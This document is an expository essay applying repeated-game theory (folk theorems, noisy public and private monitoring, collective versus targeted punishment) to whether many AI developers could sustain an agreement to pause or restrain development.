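# Can many AI developers keep an agreement to hold back? Cooperation with many players and noisy monitoring

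## What a restraint agreement is, and why numbers and noise might defeat it

A restraint agreement is a deal in which each party gives up an action that would benefit it alone, provided the others do too. Fishing villages strike such deals over catches, firms (usually illegally) over prices, and states over weapons. In 2026 some AI developers began asking for a deal among themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June that it would support a pause in AI development if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions.

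In all these deals, each party does best when the others hold back and it does not, and no party sees perfectly what the others are doing. A common argument is that these two problems make the deals fail once there are many parties. The rival view is that having more parties rules out some ways of watching and punishing, but others still work.

### From a meadow to AI

David Hume gave the argument its best-known form in *Of the origin of government*, a chapter of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each easily knows the other's mind and sees that the project ends if he fails to do his part. A thousand people cannot do the same, because they would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and struggle more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Hume's remedy was government,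 because magistrates have a direct interest in seeing the work done, don't need to consult anyone, and can make the thousand do their parts.

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the arithmetic behind the anecdote in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a shared benefit is worth 100 to a group and costs 15 to provide. In a group of five equal members, each gets 20, so any one of them would pay the whole cost alone. In a group of ten, each gets 10, and nobody would. In a group of a thousand, each gets a tenth of a unit, and nobody notices whether a given member has paid. Olson concluded that very large groups provide themselves with nothing unless someone coerces the members or rewards them individually for contributing. Middle-sized groups, whose members do notice each other, might or might not provide the benefit. So even in Olson's account, large groups fail partly because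 members don't notice what others do. Olson granted in a footnote that a group can offset some of this effect by publicising who has contributed, though he knew of no group that had done much more than improve information.

The AI version adds that the number of parties is rising and that nobody can stop the increase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" in January 2026, five months before his company set out its conditions for a pause. He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declines to build it, others will do so almost as quickly. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian states would carry on, and no existing enforcement mechanism could get them to stop. He did leave room for a slight slowing, in which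 democracies deny chips to autocracies and govern their own companies under a common legal framework. That framework would serve as Hume's magistrate within the bloc of democracies, but no equivalent authority would exist above the bloc.

Others think the spread has already gone too far. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argued that AI was moving away from the assumption behind most policy that a few developers train closed models with immense amounts of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models). An opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, *The Perils of Pausing AI*, declared restraint too late because Chinese hackers had already used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, against Taiwanese government websites. Using an existing model does not show that the hackers could train a stronger one, and a pause is an agreement among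 those who could.

The case against restraint starts from the growing number of organisations able to build advanced AI. As that number rises, each has less reason to think that its own conduct decides the outcome, each sees less of what the others are doing, and it becomes more likely that at least one will refuse any terms. No government has authority over all of them. On this argument, every developer can work this out, so they all expect the agreement to fail and none holds back.

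### Four meanings of "many"

Having many developers creates several problems that need different remedies. One is that there are more parties to watch. An inspectorate that can make twelve visits a year can visit each of three developers every quarter, but each of sixty developers only once every five years. This is mostly a problem of cost, and a larger budget eases it, provided the inspectors know where to look.

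Olson worried mainly that each party in a larger group has less effect on the whole. One breach then changes little, so the others have little reason to react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that if a smaller part of the group already gains from cooperating on its own, its members cannot punish free riders by quitting without hurting themselves. Olson's worry seems to apply less to AI developers than to herdsmen on a common, because a single frontier developer that presses on while the rest wait may change everyone's position.

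A developer may also refuse to join. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 86% with three developers, 36% with twenty, and less than 1% with a hundred. How much a refusal damages the agreement depends on whether it needs every developer. Olson thought cartels usually needed everyone, because an outsider can take whatever the members give up. Anthropic has made a similar point about AI, saying that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

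Negotiation also gets harder as the number of parties grows. Ten parties form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's list of questions to settle includes what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. But the parties do most of this work once, at the start, and they can reduce it by letting one body draft a text that each then accepts or rejects.

### A dilemma with N players

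Hume and Olson both concluded that the remedy for large groups is coercion. The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, answered that restraint can benefit even a purely selfish party when the same parties interact repeatedly, because each can then base its conduct on what the others did before. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and a small one is enough to check Taylor's claim.

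Take N developers. In each period each one either holds back (cooperates) or presses on (defects). The payoffs are:

- 1 to each developer if all hold back;
- 0 to each if all press on;
- 1 + g to a developer that presses on alone, so that g is the extra gain from cheating;
- −l to a developer that holds back alone, so that l is the loss from being the only one to do so.

Between these extremes, a developer's payoff rises linearly with the share of the others who hold back. A single period of the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gets a higher payoff by pressing on, whatever the others do, but if all press on, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get if all held back. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, tested this game in the laboratory with groups of two to nine people.

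Now let the game repeat, and let each developer give next period's payoff a weight δ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Suppose all follow one rule: hold back as long as everyone has held back so far, and after any breach press on for good. Suppose also that everyone sees every breach at once. A developer that keeps to the rule earns 1 in every period, which is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

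A developer that cheats earns 1 + g now and 0 ever after. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The developer needs a δ of at least one half if g = 1, meaning that cheating doubles one period's payoff, and at least three quarters if g = 3. The threat behind the rule is credible because a developer that held back while everyone else pressed on would only lose l. This result is the simplest of the folk theorems, which state that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome.

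The condition does not depend on N, the number of players. A cheat's payoff falls from 1 to 0 whether one player punishes or 999 do. Hume's thousand people could therefore drain their meadow if each of them saw every shirker and the gain from shirking were no larger in a group of a thousand than in a pair.

The second "if" can fail. Suppose N firms share a market worth N, and a firm that breaks the agreement captures all of it. Then 1 + g = N, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, which rises towards 1 as N grows. The small shares that worried Olson have a milder effect. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) uses an example in which each player's payoff is the fraction of the group that cooperates, minus a fixed cost c if that player cooperates. Each player's cooperation adds only 1/N to that fraction, so cheating becomes more tempting as the group grows. The required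 δ is (c − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N), which rises with N but never exceeds c. The table uses c = 0.6.

| Number of parties | Lowest δ if the gain from cheating is fixed (g = 1) | Lowest δ if each party's effect shrinks (c = 0.6) | Lowest δ if a cheat takes everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.999 |

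Martínez-Martínez and Normann point out, from standard models of competition among a few firms, that the required patience can even fall as a group grows. This can happen when the conflict that follows a breach hurts everyone more as the number of participants rises. So theory gives no general rule for how group size affects the patience required. For AI, much depends on which column fits, and the last column fits a developer who believes that the leader takes everything.

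Some people deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. A reader of *Why I think pause is impossible*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objected that if hasty development may end with AI systems in control, a developer who cheats loses along with everyone else and so gains nothing by cheating early. In the notation above, g would then be negative and the condition would hold at any δ. The essay's author replied that the developers who break a pause would be the most reckless ones, who do not see the risk that way. Taylor thought that many problems of shared benefit are milder than a prisoner's dilemma, but used the dilemma anyway in order to "assume the worst". The same assumption makes sense here, because an agreement that can survive a prisoner's dilemma can also survive milder payoffs.

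Meeting the condition does not guarantee restraint, because everyone pressing on forever is also an equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing course alone. A developer that expects the others to press on will do so too. Doubt about whether others will cooperate, even where cooperation could last, is called strategic uncertainty. In Lawfare's account of an earlier call for a six-month pause, tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

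### Patience, survival and delay

The discount factor, δ, reflects both the players' patience and the chance that their relationship survives to the next period. Hume attributed much of human misconduct to a lack of patience, our preferring what is near to what is remote. Experimenters set δ through the chance of survival. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) describes the usual laboratory method, which is to end the game at random after each round with a probability that the players know. In one of the two-player experiments it reviews, moving from a single round to a 75% chance of another round raised cooperation fourfold.

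Slow detection also lowers δ, because a "period" in the model is the time a developer can cheat before the others respond. If r is the yearly rate of impatience, h the yearly rate at which such relationships break up, and D the delay in years, then δ = e^(−(r + h)D). With r = 0.1 and h = 0.2, δ is 0.975 if the others take a month to find out. If they take three years, δ is 0.41, and the same developer now cheats at g = 1. The break-even delay is about 2.3 years. If AI moves so fast that h is 1, which means a 63% chance that the relationship ends within a year, the break-even delay falls to about seven and a half months. Halving the delay raises δ exactly as much as halving both r and h, and is probably easier to arrange.

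*Why I think pause is impossible* challenges the survival term by arguing that whoever first reaches a decisive lead ends the game, and that folk theorems need a positive probability that the game goes on forever. The second claim is wrong. A game with a 90% chance of continuing each round is certain to end eventually, yet 0.9 is still comfortably above a threshold of one half. A footnote in the essay makes the better point that a player chooses this ending and profits from it, whereas the random endings in the standard model favour nobody. The condition derived above does not cover that case.

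### What the parties can see

The derivation also assumed perfect monitoring, in which everyone sees all past actions. Some promises about AI come close to this. If developers agree not to publicly release models above some level of ability, they will all see a breach the same day it happens.

Under public monitoring, all developers see the same noisy signal, such as published test scores. A sudden jump in a rival's scores might come from a forbidden training run or from an improvement that the agreement allows. Either way, every developer sees the jump and knows that the others see it too.

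Private monitoring means that each party sees only its own noisy signal. For example, one company might hear from a new recruit that a former employer is training a large model, while a government intercepts a message that it will not share. If a party punishes another on such evidence, those who lack the evidence may think the punisher broke the agreement. Promises not to train a model at all probably fall under public or private monitoring, because Anthropic describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

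Noise makes the number of parties matter again. If a single public signal shows each period only whether anyone pressed on, and it contains no errors, that one bit can support cooperation in a group of any size, as Sugaya and Wolitzky note. But if each party oversteps by accident in 1% of periods, say because a team miscounts its compute, the signal reports a breach in 2% of periods with two parties, about 10% with ten, 63% with a hundred, and nearly all with a thousand. If the parties punish every report, a large agreement collapses almost at once although nobody meant to cheat. If they ignore the reports, deliberate cheating goes unpunished. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under this kind of noise, the information needed to support cooperation grows in proportion to the size of the group, so a larger group needs more informative signals about who did what.

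No single body of evidence can settle how far real parties overcome these obstacles. Theory shows what is possible under stated assumptions, but not which assumptions fit. Laboratory experiments let researchers set δ and the quality of information, which Dal Bó and Fréchette note are hard to observe elsewhere, but the groups and the stakes are small. Villages that share forests and fisheries have real livelihoods at risk and decades of history, though researchers more easily find the arrangements that survived. Cartels resemble AI developers more closely in their secrecy and profits, but the ones on record are largely those that were caught. Treaties show how states behave with no higher authority over them, though the cases are few and differ in many ways. The record of AI developers is the most direct evidence, but it is only a few years long.

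## Theory: cooperation among a few players who see each other imperfectly

If two developers see each other's actions perfectly, they can keep an agreement to hold back whenever δ is at least g/(1 + g), without ever carrying out the punishment they threaten. With noisy monitoring, an honest developer sometimes looks like a cheat. How the two can respond depends on whether they see the same signals and whether those signals suggest which one cheated.

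### Price wars that nobody provoked

The classic model of noisy public signals, from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), describes a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep the price up. Each firm knows its own output but can't see its rivals'. It sees only the market price, which also moves with demand, so a low price could mean that a rival overproduced or just that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price, and each produces its share of the restricted output while the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing as much as they would without an agreement, and then return to restraint.

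No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm can work this out, so they all know that a price war began with weak demand. They still go through with it, because a firm that restricted its output while the others flooded the market would lose money. And if the firms ignored low prices that they knew came from weak demand, each would start to overproduce, because doing so would no longer risk a price war.

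In Green and Porter's numerical example, the firms check the price weekly, and each week of restraint has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week price war. Restraint then lasts 40 weeks on average, and the firms spend about a fifth of their time in price wars even though no firm has cheated. The cartel in this model would fall apart without these price wars, which economists had often taken as a sign that a cartel was falling apart.

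The same reasoning gives the cost of false alarms (signals of cheating when nobody has cheated) for two developers. Suppose both see a public alarm, such as an unexplained jump in worldwide chip purchases. It goes off with probability p in a period when both hold back, and with a higher probability q when one presses on. After an alarm both press on for T periods, earning 0, and then return to restraint. If V is the value of the agreement at the start of a period of restraint, then

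V = 1 + δ[(1 − p)V + pδᵀV].

An alarm therefore costs each developer δ(1 − δᵀ)V. Pressing on brings a gain of g and raises the chance of an alarm by q − p, so holding back pays when

(q − p) × δ(1 − δᵀ)V ≥ g.

If the developers choose the mildest punishment that still deters cheating, the two sides are equal, and each developer's average payoff per period works out at

1 − gp/(q − p).

With g = 1, p = 10% and q = 90%, that is 0.875, compared with 1 under perfect monitoring. In practice the developers lose slightly more, because T has to be a whole number. They also need a δ of at least 0.59 instead of 0.50.

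The formula does not contain δ, so once developers are patient enough to use the scheme, more patience does not reduce the loss from false alarms. Only a better signal or a smaller temptation reduces it. If q is no more than (1 + g) times p, no punishment works, however long. With g = 1, an alarm must be more than twice as likely after a breach as without one.

### Signals that show who cheated

The firms in Green and Porter's model rely on collective punishment. The price depends only on total output, so the firms cannot tell from it which of them overproduced. Even if they suspected one firm, they could not punish only that firm, because they control only how much they produce.

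In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved that patient players can avoid nearly all of this waste if the public signals are rich enough. Their central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of public signals as a deviation by the other. *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), a set of notes on the theorem, adds that games generally meet this condition if there are at least as many possible public outcomes as any two players have actions between them. Two developers with two actions each need four outcomes. A single on-or-off alarm provides only two, while a separate on-or-off report on each developer provides four.

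Suppose the agreement gives each developer a small allowance of advanced training. When the report on developer A comes back bad, A gives up some of its future allowance to developer B. This gives A a reason to comply, and because B gains what A loses, a false alarm transfers value without destroying it. The only loss comes from permitting the total allowance. More patient developers can make do with a smaller allowance, because a slight change that lasts a long time is enough to outweigh g. Patience can therefore make the loss from a targeted sanction (one that falls only on the suspect) almost vanish, although it did nothing to reduce the loss from collective punishment.

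### Why private signals are harder

Now suppose that every period each developer gets a report on the other that only the recipient sees and that is right 90% of the time. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used this accuracy in an experiment and explained the difficulty it creates. Suppose A and B both follow the obvious rule of holding back until a bad report arrives and then pressing on.

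Under this rule, B is certain to hold back in the first period. If A still gets a bad report, A must conclude that it is wrong, because a report that is sometimes mistaken cannot change a belief A holds with certainty. A's best next move depends on whether B is about to punish, which depends on the report B received about A. Because A held back, there is a 90% chance that B's report was good. If the errors are independent, this chance is the same whether A's own report was good or bad. So if holding back is best after a good report, it is also best after a bad one, and A ignores the report.

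B can foresee that A will ignore the first report, so B can press on in the first period, gain g and lose nothing. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, point out that more precise monitoring doesn't help. At 99.9% accuracy, A would be just as sure that the bad report was a mistake. Public signals avoid the problem. After a public alarm, A still knows that B is innocent, but also knows that B saw the alarm and will now press on, which gives A a reason to do the same.

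Even if A and B did stick to the rule, each would soon be unsure whether the other was still holding back. After one period of mutual restraint, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them has seen a bad report and started to punish without the other knowing. After five periods, the chance that neither has started is only 35%. Under public monitoring, they would at least start punishing at the same time.

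Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general result along these lines, which Jehiel and Samuelson summarise. Suppose signals are independent, players never randomise, and a player always acts the same way when it holds the same beliefs about what the other has seen. Then the only equilibria repeat an equilibrium of the one-period game, which here means that both developers press on forever. Much of the theoretical work since then has examined which of these assumptions can be dropped.

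### Ways round the belief problem

One way is for the players to leave some doubt about what they will do. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B has been pressing on from the start, a bad report raises that to 50% and a good report lowers it to about 1%, so A has a reason to react to the reports. Tadashi Sekiguchi used this idea to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though only with nearly perfect signals. The players also have to keep updating their beliefs about each other as the game goes on.

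*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999, published in a journal in 2002), by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, shows how to make those beliefs irrelevant. Each player randomises so that the other is always indifferent between holding back and pressing on. A simple version works for A and B. Let g = l = 1, so that holding back lowers a developer's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, and let δ = 0.9. A holds back after a good report, and holds back with probability 31% after a bad one.

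By holding back, B raises the chance of a good report from 10% to 90%. This raises the chance that A holds back next period by 0.8 × 0.69, or about 0.56, which is worth 1.11 to B next period and exactly 1 today. That equals what B gives up by holding back, whatever reports A has received so far. B is therefore indifferent and willing to follow the same rule, which makes A indifferent too. In the long run each holds back about 84% of the time. The average payoff is 0.875, the same as with the public alarm, and it approaches 1 only as the errors disappear.

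This equilibrium is fragile because nobody has a positive reason to follow it. B would do best always to press on if A forgave 35% of bad reports instead of 31%, and always to hold back if A forgave 25%. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* proves that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, meaning that small changes in how potential opponents behave can upset them. The rule also requires players to react more strongly when their signals are worse, so at 80% accuracy A could forgive only 7% of bad reports. Subjects did the opposite in a laboratory experiment that Aoyagi and colleagues review. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) shows that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, strategies of this kind cannot support the full range of cooperative outcomes, even as the noise vanishes.

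Another approach deals with poor signals by collecting many of them. Matsushima (2004) divided the game into long review phases. A player behaves the same way throughout a phase while the other counts bad signals and, at the end, probably punishes if there are too many. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gives an example in which a good signal arrives on 60% of days if the other player cooperates and on 30% if it does not. One day's signal is weak evidence. Over a year, though, the player should see about 219 good days if the other cooperates and 110 if it does not, a gap that chance would almost never close. The players also have to set the threshold and the penalty so that neither gains by cheating for just a few weeks.

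Matsushima's original argument requires independent signals, because a player must not be able to tell how its own review is going. A player that knew it had already failed or safely passed would stop cooperating for the rest of the phase. Real signals are often correlated. If a newly published technique raises every developer's test scores, each developer looks like a cheat to the other, and each can guess that it does. *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts* (Matsushima 2002) showed that two players can often solve this problem by counting only events whose probability doesn't depend on the common shock. This requires enough different possible signals for such an event to exist.

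According to the earlier calculation of break-even delays, a one-year wait for a review to end would be short enough if relationships break up at a yearly rate of 0.2, but too long at a rate of 1.

In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski extended results on cooperation to general games by assuming nearly perfect monitoring. As Sugaya describes their construction, players' beliefs about the past don't matter at the start of each block of periods, but within a block the players coordinate based on what they have seen. This works because each is confident that the other saw the same thing. In a block of 20 periods, with one report on each of two players per period, all 40 reports are correct 96% of the time if each report is 99.9% accurate, but less than 2% of the time if each is 90% accurate.

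In another kind of near-agreement, both players almost always receive the same signal, whether or not it is correct. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, found that players can always coordinate in this setting if their behaviour depends only on the last few signals. A misunderstanding eventually drops out of such a short memory but may persist in a longer one.

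*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) has the most general result for two players. It proves the folk theorem for almost all two-player games, provided each player can receive enough different signals, and the players don't need to talk or share a public lottery. The approach, explained in Sugaya's 2012 paper, takes the blocks of Hörner and Olszewski and replaces each period with a whole review. Between reviews the players tell each other what they will do next, and in the full version they do this through their actions instead of words. This allows for very noisy signals but multiplies the waiting, so a block of ten year-long reviews would take ten years.

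### Reporting and inspecting

Players can coordinate punishments more easily if they can talk. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems in which players publicly announce their private signals. Everyone hears the same announcements, so everyone knows when a punishment starts and ends.

Honest reports are hard to get because no hard evidence exposes a lie about a private signal. A common solution is to ensure that a party's report never affects its own payoff. This is awkward with only two developers, A and B. If B's report lowers A's payoff and raises B's, B has a reason to lie. If it lowers A's payoff and nobody gains, the two lose value needlessly whenever the report is wrong. A third party can receive what A loses, so having more players helps in this respect. Sugaya showed that even two players can cooperate if each one's actions statistically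 affect the other's signals, because they can discourage lying by threatening to punish each other.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies both kinds of theorem to companies that agree to tell each other about security breaches. This resembles an agreement among AI developers because a company can secretly withhold what it promised to disclose. The paper finds that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem applies if each company's reports receive a public rating, even an inaccurate one. Without a rating body, the companies can get a similar result from a platform where each reports whether it thinks the others are complying, because Kandori and Matsushima's theorem then applies. Some cartels have also set up ways to share sales figures. But competition law often forbids companies to share such information, and it might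 complicate a restraint agreement too.

Players can also sustain cooperation by inspecting one another instead of talking. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004), each player normally gets a noisy private signal but can pay to see exactly what another player did in that period. The folk theorem then holds for any finite inspection cost, because the players need to inspect only occasionally. For example, an inspection that costs five periods' worth of payoff, carried out once every hundred periods, costs an average of 5% of one period's payoff per period. Higher inspection costs do require more patient players.

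No player will spend resources inspecting a party that is certain to comply, and in this model players can't see whether the others are inspecting. So they have to act unpredictably now and then to give each other a reason to inspect. A treaty that paid a separate inspectorate would avoid this problem, though someone would still have to make sure the inspectorate did its job.

All these theorems assume that δ is close to 1, but they differ in what else they require.

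| Approach | Signals | Time needed before the others respond | What the players have to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted sanctions based on public signals | Can be noisy, but must distinguish one player's deviation from another's | One period | Follow a shared record |
| Indifference through randomising | Nearly perfect, to get close to full cooperation | One period | Randomise with exact probabilities |
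| Review phases | Almost any accuracy; independent, or varied enough to filter out common shocks | A whole phase | Behave consistently and keep count |
| Blocks under nearly perfect monitoring | Nearly perfect | Up to a block of several periods | Coordinate through their actions |
| Sugaya's general two-player theorem | Almost any accuracy, with many possible signals | Up to a block of several reviews | Infer what the other has seen and communicate through actions |
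| Public reporting | Can be noisy, but must reveal something about each player's actions | Varies | Report honestly |
| Occasional exact inspection | Free signals can be very poor, if exact inspection is available | Until the next inspection | Inspect even when they expect compliance |

### How much patience a noisy signal requires

Most folk theorems fix the quality of the signals and then let the players be as patient as necessary. This leaves open how much patience a given signal requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, answer this with a limit that applies to every equilibrium, whether signals are public or private:

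gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probability of each signal. If a signal y has probability p(y) when the player complies and p′(y) when it deviates, detectability is the sum over all signals of (p(y) − p′(y))²/p(y). Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies over the course of the game. Payoffs have to vary because, with noisy signals, the players can deter cheating only if they sometimes carry out rewards and punishments. As monitoring becomes perfect, detectability grows without limit and the necessary variance falls to zero, which fits the earlier case where punishment never happened.

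Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the limit with a prisoner's dilemma in which g = l = 1 and a separate signal about each player is right with probability π. Detectability is then (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)), which is 7.1 when the signals are right 90% of the time, 0.17 at 60%, and 0.04 at 55%. Going from 60% to 55% halves the signal's advantage over a coin toss but cuts detectability to about a quarter. The players then need roughly four times as much patience, measured by δ/(1 − δ).

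In this game, the inequality rules out any cooperation if δ is below about 0.55 when signals are right 60% of the time, 0.83 when they are right 55% of the time, or 0.992 when they are right 51% of the time. At 90% accuracy it adds nothing, because the developers need a δ of at least 0.5 even when they see everything. For a fast-moving AI industry with the rates used above (r = 0.1 and h = 1), weekly reports correspond to a δ of about 0.98. At that δ, the inequality rules out cooperation if the reports are right 51% of the time. It doesn't if they are right 55% of the time, although cooperation could still fail for other reasons.

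More frequent checks don't necessarily make cooperation easier to sustain. If a developer splits a weekly report into seven daily ones with the same total information, 1 − δ and the detectability in each report both fall to about a seventh, so their ratio stays about the same. The shorter response delay recommended earlier helps only if the evidence also arrives sooner.

The limit also applies when one trusted body receives all the evidence, because Sugaya and Wolitzky derive it by assuming a neutral mediator who sees every signal and privately advises each player. A central inspectorate can keep the parties from losing track of each other's beliefs, but if the total evidence is too weak for the parties' level of patience, it has to find better evidence.

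They also prove a partial converse. Suppose that signals are public, each player has its own independent signal, and no signal is extremely rare. If detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ, the players can reach almost any outcome that they all prefer to what they would get without cooperating. The two results don't give a single cut-off, but both depend on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ.

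### What "possible in equilibrium" means

A theorem that restraint is possible in equilibrium means that two developers who both expected that arrangement would have no reason to break it. It does not show that they would come to expect it. In every version of the game described here, it is also an equilibrium for both to press on forever, however good the signals are.

The theorems also assume that the players know each other's payoffs, how often false alarms occur and how a breach would change the signals. Green and Porter assumed a stable industry because firms could not plausibly have accurate expectations in a changing one. AI developers may find these things harder to learn than railways did. A test that reliably detects a forbidden training run in one generation of models may miss one in the next, and the parties would learn the new error rate only by experience.

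The demands on the players' reasoning are probably less of an obstacle than they look. Equilibria with private signals involve complicated randomisation, yet Aoyagi and colleagues' subjects cooperated about as often with private signals as with perfect ones. Jehiel and Samuelson suggest one way simple reasoning might even help. In their model, players consult a record of what other people did in similar games, which leaves out the private signals those people saw. A player sorts the record into situations where nobody had yet defected and all the others. In a small illustrative record, players cooperated 5/8 of the time in the first group and 1/4 of the time in the second, so the player concludes that defecting would make its partner much less likely to cooperate. The player is mistaken, because the partner can't see the defection and reacts only to a noisy signal. But this belief gives the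 player a reason not to defect that fully informed players lack, and under some conditions it sustains cooperation.

The negative results are firmer than the positive ones. A folk theorem shows that at least one arrangement would work if everyone followed it, while Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit applies to every possible equilibrium. So if two developers' signals are too weak for their level of patience, cleverer rules for responding to those signals will not sustain the agreement.

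## Theory: what changes as the number of players grows

Suppose each party keeping an agreement has a 2% chance per period of triggering a false alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement. With N parties, the chance of a needless collapse is then 1 − 0.98ᴺ per period, or about 10% with 5 parties, 33% with 20 and 64% with 50. The agreement lasts about ten periods on average with 5 parties and less than two with 50.

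Better inspections could lower the false alarm rate, but to keep the risk of collapse at 10% per period, the rate would have to fall to 0.2% per party in a group of 50 and 0.01% per party in a group of 1,000. Alternatively, the parties could respond to alarms differently.

### Punishing everyone

In the earlier game, N developers each hold back or press on, with g = 1. Now the developers also see a public report on each of them every period. A report wrongly shows a breach by a compliant developer 2% of the time and misses a real breach 10% of the time. As in Green and Porter's cartel, after any report of a breach, all the developers press on for a while and then hold back again.

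The earlier formula for losses from false alarms gives an average payoff of 0.88 with 5 developers and 0.45 with 20, compared with 1 under perfect monitoring. With 32 or more developers, no punishment, however long, deters cheating, because somebody's report will probably come back bad anyway and a developer's own breach raises the chance of punishment too little.

The group could instead punish only when at least k bad reports arrive in the same period. This reduces false alarms, but a breach affects whether punishment starts only if exactly k − 1 of the other developers happen to have bad reports in that period. With 50 developers, cooperation requires the least patience when the threshold is three bad reports. Punishment then starts in 8% of periods when everyone complies and in 24% when one developer cheats. The table gives the best threshold for each group size, assuming the harshest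 punishment, in which everyone presses on forever.

| Developers | Chance of at least one false report per period | Best threshold (bad reports) | Lowest δ at which collective punishment works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% | 1 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 33% | 1 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 64% | 3 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 87% | 5 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 43 | 0.9999997 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | over 400 | above 1 − 10⁻⁴⁰ |

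With weekly reports and the fast-moving industry assumed earlier, δ is about 0.98, which is high enough for 50 developers to meet this condition and just high enough for 100. At these thresholds, however, 50 developers would lose about half the value of the agreement to false alarms, and 100 would lose about two thirds. A thousand developers would need to care about payoffs millions of periods away, and ten thousand would need a horizon of more than 10⁴⁰ periods.

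Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this pattern is general. If each player's conduct includes some independent noise, collective punishment can support cooperation only when 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large compared with N. This holds even if everyone sees every individual outcome perfectly, because the whole group still receives a single reward or penalty. If the threshold for punishment is lenient, one player's conduct is very unlikely to change whether the group is punished, and if it is strict, the group is punished almost all the time.

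Their definition of collective punishment covers any arrangement in which all the players' prospects change in fixed proportion to one another, including one with two blocs where whatever helps one hurts the other. So penalizing a whole bloc for one company's breach still counts as collective punishment, and it becomes ineffective as the blocs grow.

Sugaya and Wolitzky describe their theorem as a formal version of Hume's doubt that the threat of "the abandoning of the whole project" could keep a thousand people cooperating. As in the simple model, the threat can work when monitoring is perfect, but with independent noise it fails unless the thousand people are extremely patient.

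If the others can take away one developer's benefits without losing their own, each developer cares only about its own report, which comes back bad 2% of the time if the developer complies and 90% of the time if it cheats. The required δ is then 0.54 whether there are 5 developers or 10,000. The Quebec maple syrup federation polices its more than 7,000 producers individually in this way. But targeted sanctions require evidence about each party, which may be scarce in a large group.

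### When one player hardly moves the signal

Economists have known since about 1980 that large groups have trouble cooperating when they see only a noisy total. Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) studied games in which each player has only a small effect on what everyone observes. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) and al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000, 2001) found related results for groups whose public signal can take only a limited number of values. In all this work, the discount factor stays fixed as the number of players grows, and play approaches what the players would do if they played only once.

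The folk theorems do the reverse, fixing the number of players and letting δ approach 1. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but neither describes a group that is both fairly large and fairly patient.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, turned the older limits into a formula. They borrowed a measure called differential privacy, which computer scientists use to check that published statistics reveal little about any one person. Here it measures how little the signal reveals about any one player. In its simplest form, let γ be the largest amount by which one player can change the probability of any event that others observe. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, then in every period

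gain from cheating that the group can deter ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × γ.

A player who cheats today risks only a change in how the others behave later. That change can reduce the value of the player's future payoffs by at most δ/(1 − δ) times one period's payoff range, and cheating changes the probability of any reaction by at most γ.

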